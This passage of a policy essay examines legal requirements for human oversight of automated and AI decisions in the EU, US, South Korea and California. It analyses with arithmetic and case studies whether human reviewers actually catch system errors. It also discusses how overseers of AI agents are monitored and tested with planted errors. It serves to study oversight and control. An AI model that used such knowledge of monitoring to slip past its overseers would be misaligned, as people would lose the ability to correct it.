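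**Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly.** A benefits officer who sees a fraud score of 0.5 needs to know whether it means a 50 percent chance of fraud or a rank in the middle of all claimants. If fraud is rare, a claimant in the middle of the ranking is almost certainly honest. The provider must consider the available interpretation methods and tools, but the Act does not prescribe any particular one.

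Overseers must be able to **disregard, override or reverse the output**, and to decide not to use the system at all in a particular situation. The provider can build the controls, but only the deployer can make sure that staff may use them without being punished. Reversing an output does not always undo the harm. An officer who restores a suspended payment cannot undo an eviction that took place in the meantime.

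Overseers need to be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. A machine is often safe when it stands still, but the safe state for a benefits system is less obvious, because stopping it could mean that existing payments continue or that nobody is paid. The provider and the agency have to decide before an emergency what stopping will do.

Article 14 does not require an agency that depends on the system to have a fallback. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but this concerns the provider's product and does not oblige an agency to keep enough trained staff to assess claims by hand.

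### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second person's check, like one AI model's check of another, achieves little if both make the same mistake, which is likely when two people look at the same blurred photograph. The requirement to verify separately keeps the second person from copying the first, but the photograph can still mislead them both.

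A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay in a country. The exception is not limited to emergencies, when police may have good reason not to wait for a second officer.

### Duties of providers and deployers

Article 14 lets the provider ensure oversight through measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's obligations, and Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises them.

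| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively | Use it according to the provider's instructions |
| Oversight measures | Build them in where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer | Carry out the measures assigned to it |
| Overseers | Enable them to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
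| Problems in use | Correct a system that does not comply, or withdraw it | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use when necessary |

Dividing oversight duties between the provider and its customer makes sense because a software company cannot set a hospital's staffing levels, and a hospital usually cannot redesign the software. But the division also lets a provider shift a difficult problem to its customer. A company could sell a program that produces hundreds of doubtful alerts a day, with instructions that a specialist must review each one. If the hospital does not have enough specialists, each side can blame the other when a patient is harmed. A regulator could question such instructions under the requirement that oversight measures match the system's risks and context of use, but it would need to know how hospitals work in practice.

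Article 26 is stricter about training than the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which the EU relaxed in 2026. Under the general duty, providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Deployers must still make sure that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training.

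Under the AI Act, someone subject to a decision based on a listed high-risk system can, in many cases, demand an explanation of the system's role. The Act does not give them a right to have a human remake the decision. For that, they need the GDPR or another law, such as one that allows appeals against a public authority's decisions.

### The delay to 2027 and beyond

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. The duties for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for regulated products by a year.

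| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 at the latest |

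The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, including copies sold later. If a company sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program to new customers in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly, but companies will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

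The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. For a claimant whose benefits agency uses an older system, the relevant date may be 2030. Until then, protection must come from the GDPR, administrative law and any rules the agency has adopted.

The European Union removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where the product's own safety law already provides equal or better protection. This could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it could also weaken oversight if officials treat a general safety duty as equivalent to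 the five specific abilities in Article 14.

### The missing technical standard

The EU's main reason for the delay was that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into technical specifications. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law once the standard has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. A provider can comply without following a standard, but must then work out what "effectively overseen" means and persuade the authorities that its answer is right.

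One standard, EN 18286, is now available. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it helps providers meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Quality management covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work, and a provider could do this well and still sell a system whose warnings nobody notices.

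The standard for Article 14 is at an earlier stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by Germany's national standards body, is the draft of prEN 18229-3 on human oversight. The public could comment on it until October 7, 2026. Its table of contents lists several subjects on which Article 14 is silent or vague:

- how quickly an overseer must react
- what to do when a person cannot technically intervene in real time
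- overload and conflicts among overseers' tasks
- testing for automation bias
- the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer
- ways to keep reviewers of biometric matches independent

Testing for automation bias would improve on asking overseers to be aware of it. The draft's section on real-time intervention matters for systems like Knight Capital's, which did most of its damage before anyone could find the fault. It also separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event, so a provider would have to consider which of these could stop a given harm in time.

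CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to publish the standards sooner. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft approved in the public enquiry can skip the final vote. The committee will then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. Providers get the standards earlier, but the version they build to could still contain weaknesses that commenters identified during the enquiry.

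On November 27, 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters because the legislature left open how well an overseer has to perform, so the people who write the standard will largely decide what evidence a provider needs.

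### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law takes the opposite approach to some medical software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns of data.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
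3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that looks for torn ligaments in MRI scans fails the first condition and remains a device. A program that suggests antidepressants from a patient's written history could meet the conditions if it shows the psychiatrist the basis for each suggestion. Software that is not a device does not need FDA clearance or approval before a hospital uses it.

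The FDA's guidance on these conditions recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in terms the professional can understand. Software for urgent decisions can fail the conditions, because a doctor who has to act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for an alarm.

The FDA relaxed one point of this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers had complained that they had to invent alternatives no competent doctor would choose. But the software now determines when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single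 recommendation has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

This policy addresses error, on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons for bad advice will reject it. It leaves privacy and discrimination to other laws. The software must enable doctors to review the reasons for its advice, but the legal test does not require proof that they do so. In the antidepressant experiment described earlier, clinicians who saw explanations for wrong recommendations still made poor choices. The exemption is easier to defend when the professional has independent evidence and time to consult it.

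### South Korea, US agencies and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, drinking water, transport, hiring, loans and public services. Businesses that provide these systems must have people manage and supervise them, and must also plan for risks, protect users and be able to explain results as far as technically feasible. Because the Act addresses threats to life, physical safety and basic rights, it covers dangerous errors even when they affect everyone equally.

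The Korean duty is much less detailed than Article 14, and it applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. The EU requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, but Korea generally places no equivalent duty on organisations that only use AI products. The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. That fine is negligible for a large company, though an order to correct or suspend a service could cost it far more.

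US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

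The memorandum covers error, discrimination and privacy together, and it treats oversight as one measure among several. It has two weaknesses. An agency can argue that the software's output was only one factor, not a principal basis for the decision, which is the same argument organisations make about the word "solely" in the GDPR. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice if following it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that depends on a system is the most likely to qualify for a waiver, although its dependence makes the system's errors more dangerous.

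California has a narrower and stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 1, 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has applied to insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's request.

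The Act has separate requirements for unsafe automation, discrimination and privacy. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes to improve its accuracy and reliability. The software may not discriminate, and insurers may not use patients' data beyond its stated purpose. The software also may not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients, which addresses the risk that a prediction that is accurate on average may be wrong for an individual patient.

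Like Canada's visa software, an insurer's program in California can approve a routine request but cannot refuse one. Most requests therefore go through quickly, and people review the ones where a mistake would deny a patient care. The Act specifies who must make the decision and what they must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review, so it does not guarantee that refusals are careful. A physician with a long queue of proposed denials can approve them as routinely as any other reviewer.

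## Whether human oversight makes automated decisions safer

Laws that require human oversight depend on the assumption that the overseer can detect the system's errors, has the power and time to act on them, and wants to do so. The overseer must also remove more errors than they add, since they can reverse correct decisions too.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

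*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first part counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer introduces. The table shows the results for a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 74% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 57% |
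| 1% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 2% |

Review slightly lowers the error rate of a system that errs 5 percent of the time. With the same reviewer, a system that errs 1 percent of the time ends up with an error rate of about 2.5 percent, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8 percent for this reviewer. To improve the 1 percent system, the reviewer would have to catch the same share of errors while overturning fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions.

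In practice, reviewers who catch more of a system's errors also tend to overturn more of its correct decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem seems strong enough to act on. A more suspicious reviewer acts on weaker evidence, and so does both more often. Better information can help reviewers catch more errors and overturn fewer correct decisions, whereas telling them to be more sceptical may improve the first only by worsening the second.

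The table probably makes review of very reliable systems look better than it is, because people also become less vigilant when failures are rare. If the reviewer of the 1 percent system caught only a quarter of its errors, the final error rate would be 2.7 percent. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

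### Rare catastrophic errors

An error rate counts a trivial mistake and a fatal one equally. Suppose a program sets drug doses for 100,000 patients and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Most of the errors are harmless, but ten are tenfold overdoses. Because a dose that large looks odd, a pharmacist catches nine of the ten overdoses, but only half of the other errors. The pharmacist also makes small, unnecessary changes to 2 percent of the correct doses.

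With the pharmacist's review, total errors rise from 1,000 to 2,476, but overdoses fall from ten to one. A sensible hospital would keep the pharmacist, but a regulator who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the review was harmful.

This defence of review works only if the worst errors are noticeable and the reviewer's own mistakes are mild. If one in 220 of the pharmacist's 1,980 unnecessary changes produced an equally dangerous dose, the pharmacist would cause as many disasters as they prevented. Some serious errors are also hard to notice. A doctor would probably object to sending home a severe asthmatic with pneumonia, but a reviewer could miss a debt wrongly based on averaged income because it looks like any other debt.

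### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The analysis expresses differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

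On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same kind of interface for both. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. If the participants corrected a fifth of the AI's errors, they must also have overturned about 13 percent of its correct answers. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent, so the participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors.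 The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer is better at the task than the system. But organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it.

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and drawing 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. The main result is more credible because it matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely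 different studies.

Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The second also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Neither finding proves cause and effect, because the studies also differed in other ways.

Both analyses measure average performance, mostly in experiments where nobody could be hurt, so they cannot settle whether oversight improves safety in a case like the pharmacist's. The average also has exceptions. In the knee experiment described earlier, clinicians with AI were more accurate than clinicians or AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of only people or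 only AI models, because people and AI made different errors. Having one person approve a system's answer differs from pooling several opinions, because an overseer who has already seen the answer may no longer make independent errors.

### Authority, time and motivation

Even an overseer who notices an error may be unable to correct it. In the Polish job centres mentioned earlier, advisers rarely overrode the profiling algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories from 2014 to 2019. The algorithm used data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much help a person received. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The fact that they accepted a category was therefore poor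 evidence that it was right.

A human overseer may not have enough time to intervene in an emergency. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing assumed that pilots would handle any unusual situation, but it had told them little about the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites the pilots' difficulty in overriding the software as a factor in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

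People overseeing an AI system can lose motivation even when nobody is in danger. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors the experts caught, but they suggest that requiring staff to check everything may make them less willing to check anything carefully.

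Overseers can also be influenced by their employer's interests. The EDPS summarises experiments on recruitment and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

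That experiment tested discrimination, and people may be quicker to reject a recommendation that would physically injure someone. It is still a warning about systems whose errors benefit the organisation using them. Robodebt's staff worked under targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, so questioning a debt would have worked against the target. Many staff processed the notices without a proper review.

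### Oversight as a justification for flawed systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, but officials cite that oversight as a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or reject.

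Green cites evidence that American judges often depart from the recommendations of software that estimates a defendant's risk, typically by detaining people whom the software would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

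In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment program, in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and those cases need a better safeguard than a list of warnings.

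Green would require an agency to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it effectively. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case for it. If officials trust a system only when staff frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

There is strong evidence that human reviewers often fail to correct automated systems' errors, but Green also cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of them. It is harder to prove that the promise of oversight leads officials to adopt flawed systems, because policy documents do not reveal which systems they would have rejected without it. Toronto's beach forecasts are at least consistent with this claim, since staff formally approved them but never overrode them. But if an agency would use a flawed system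 either way, removing the reviewer could leave people with even less protection.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They sensibly advise readers to ask, when they see the phrase, what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. But they go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because the losses in that analysis were relative to the AI alone. In the table above, reducing the system's own error rate from 5 to 1 percent makes review counterproductive, but still lowers the error rate after review from 4.4 to 2.5 percent.

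### Blame for the nearest person

When a supervised system fails, investigators and the public look for the person who was supposed to stop it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and deflects attention from the people who designed and managed it.

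One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error. But the operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters.

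Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them hides the decisions that misled them. The accident is also an example of the wrongful overrides in the formula, because the automatic system had responded correctly and people reversed its response, with disastrous results.

Famous accidents can show that operators sometimes take disproportionate blame, but not how often this happens. An operator in a badly designed job can still be at fault for some actions, such as watching television at the wheel of a test car.

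Overseers may not feel responsible. In a 2026 experiment, *Don't blame me*, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than participants who had one. An organisation could therefore end up with an overseer whom everyone else will hold responsible but who feels unable to affect the outcome and so has little reason to pay close attention.

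Some financial regulators have also started to question keeping a human in the loop. In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Accountability at the top of a bank puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, set the targets and hire the staff, but it does not by itself stop a wrong payment from going out.

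### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take these criticisms seriously without rejecting oversight. They propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk.

| Condition | What it means | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or the effects it has | An advisory group to England's exam regulator could not alter the algorithm that set grades in 2020 |
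| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and how to reduce it | Operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Arguably, Uber's operator in Tempe, after so many uneventful trips |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Robodebt's staff worked to meet targets for debt notices |

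In this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This partly answers Elish, because the conditions help identify when blame is misplaced. An operator who could not have known about a fault is not morally responsible for failing to correct it, but may still be legally responsible.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs because this depends on the setting, but a regulator has to answer that question. Even a reviewer with full authority, good information and good intentions may overturn too many correct decisions. Detecting this requires comparing the results with and without review.

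Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also distinguish between people who check individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce the rules. Those who look for patterns can catch errors that can't be seen in any single file, such as the lender's overestimate of the risk for all self-employed cleaners.

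### Redesigning the overseer's job

The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures during training, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. It also recommends that systems pass unclear cases, such as a benefit claim with contradictory income records, to a person. After a failure, it recommends that the organisation investigate the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the operator.

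Human review can be worthwhile even for an accurate system if the reviewer checks only the cases that the system marks as uncertain. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, and 60 of those errors are among the 1,000 cases it marks. If the reviewer from the first table checked every decision, about 248 errors would remain. If they checked only the marked cases, they would correct 30 errors and introduce about 19, leaving about 89. However, nobody would check the other 9,000 cases, which contain 40 errors.

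The EDPS also suggests having two people review critical decisions. The benefit depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The next table is based on two hypothetical reviewers who each catch half of the errors, wrongly overturn 2 percent of correct decisions and make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Final error rate, 5% system | Final error rate, 1% system |
|---|---|---|
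| No review | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| One reviewer | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Requiring agreement gives the lowest error rate for both systems because it prevents nearly all wrongful overrides. But the pair then corrects only a quarter of the system's errors. This may be acceptable for routine credit decisions, but where a missed error could kill someone, a hospital may prefer to let either reviewer stop the process, even though this causes more false alarms. In reality, two colleagues often make the same mistake, so the advantage of requiring agreement would be smaller than in the table.

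AI agents pose a further problem, because the person supervising them has to follow a long sequence of actions. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their concern as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work wears down the attention and skill it requires. Their proposals for developers include:

- asking users, before an important approval, what evidence would change their mind
- setting limits within which an agent may act without permission, so that it asks less often
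- grouping related changes so that a user can review them together
- requiring explicit verification before an action with serious consequences.

For organisations that use agents, they recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and an overseer who does not personally benefit from approving the agent's work.

Fewer, larger reviews seem promising because Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. But most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has shown that the whole set works for agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike tools that force them to think harder.

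To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns information for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because this depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. Under the formula, the alignment objection has some force for routine mistakes, since an ordinary reviewer would add nothing to a sufficiently reliable agent, but much less where a single action could destroy a hospital's records.

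### Measuring oversight

Airport security services already test their screeners with planted errors, as the EDPS and the Dutch regulator suggest for automated decisions. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving users who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used the same principle.

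The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A misplaced decimal point tests whether a caseworker reads the file, but not whether they would question a plausible figure based on the wrong rule. Staff also pay more attention when they expect test cases. That is an advantage if the organisation keeps planting errors indefinitely, but if it does so only during an annual audit, the result will probably overstate how well staff catch errors the rest of the year. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

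Tests with planted errors measure *d* but not *f*. To measure wrongful overrides, the organisation must also include many cases that experts have confirmed are correct. If reviewers wrongly overturn 10 out of 500 correct decisions, the estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. If reviewers catch half of the system's errors, review would be worthwhile when the system's error rate is above about 2 percent at the low end of that range, or about 7 percent at the high end. So a test of that size could not establish whether to review a system that errs 5 percent of the time.

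Records of how often people override a system take less work to collect but are easy to misread. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time, but that figure alone does not prove over-reliance.

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 decisions that contain 200 errors, and each team overrides 250. In the first team, 150 of the overrides are right, so the number of errors falls to 150. In the second, only 30 are right, and the number rises to 390. Both teams have an override rate of 2.5 percent. An auditor can tell them apart only by sampling both overridden and accepted decisions and working out the correct answer for each.

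Trends in the records can still help show where to look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews become shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether users stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. This could also distort the results, because staff whose pay depends on how many errors they catch have an incentive to overturn more decisions. Their employer must therefore count wrongful overrides as well.

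## Safeguards that do not rely on a person catching the error

Some safeguards work even when nobody notices a mistake in a particular case. An organisation can test a system before using it, block its most dangerous outputs automatically and track its results afterwards. The law can also make someone pay for the harm or forbid the automation.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, gave hundreds of hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the estimate is high. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

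Researchers at the University of Michigan got 0.63 in their own test, published in 2021, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. NHLBI, the US health institute that funded the work, reports in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis and the model missed 1,709 of those (67 percent). It still flagged 18 percent of all patients, and only 12 percent of those flagged had sepsis.

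Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Flagging patients whose doctors were already treating them therefore counted as a success for the model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87 to 53 percent in a test that used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

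A hospital could have discovered the problem by having the model score patients without alerting anyone, and then checking who developed sepsis. To measure the share of sepsis cases the model missed to within five percentage points, it would need about 340 sepsis patients. At Michigan's rates, that means about 5,100 hospitalisations, or six weeks of admissions. A small hospital with 300 hospitalisations a month would need about 17 months.

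Testing the model at one hospital also does not reliably show how well it will work at another. Its score ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in different places, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

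Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the original in all four. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis patients was a risk score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients than it expected.

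Even the 60 percent figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the new model catches. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed reduces the share caught from 60 to 42 percent.

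Many hospitals do not run such tests. The University of Minnesota reports that 61 percent of American hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, and that hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to do so. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original sepsis model.

Testing a system also becomes harder once staff rely on it, so the best time for a trial is before the system sends its first alert. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

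### Who has to prove what

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues for making such proof a condition of use. The paper covers machine learning that predicts a person's future to make a decision about them, such as whether to grant bail or a loan. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found 47 applications of this kind, studied eight closely and identified seven recurring flaws. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate until its developer and the organisation deploying it justify it. At present, critics usually have to show that a system does harm.

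AI systems often judge people who differ from those they learned from. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use in deciding whether to release defendants before trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. If 20 in 100 people in a risk category reoffended in the original data, only two in 100 might do so in these places, and judges would detain people who pose little danger.

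The proposal would have covered the sepsis model but not Robodebt, which applied a hand-written formula, or Toronto's beach forecasts, which made no decisions about individuals. Wang and colleagues do not claim that systems outside their category are legitimate, but a safety regulator would need to cover some of those systems too. Wang and colleagues also cite the sepsis model as an example of the limits to prediction, though the second version's results suggest that much of the trouble was bad design, which a demand for proof might have corrected.

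While a hospital tests a good model, its patients go without it, so testing requirements should be strictest where a failure would be serious and hard to reverse. Existing law imposes some of these requirements. US federal agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to carry out a conformity assessment before sale, though for most listed uses they can do it themselves. A hospital cannot learn from an assessment before sale how the product will perform on its own patients.

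### Limits that nobody can click through

Testing a system before use makes failures less frequent, and automatic limits cap the damage from those that still occur. American brokers have had to use such limits since 2011 under the market access rule. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives its staff's views on how the rule works. The broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches an exchange if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial threshold, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The controls must be automated if any electronic system helps to execute the order, even if a person typed it in. The firm reviews its controls every year, and its chief executive certifies them.

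The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012, so a legal duty to have limits does not ensure that a firm has the right ones.

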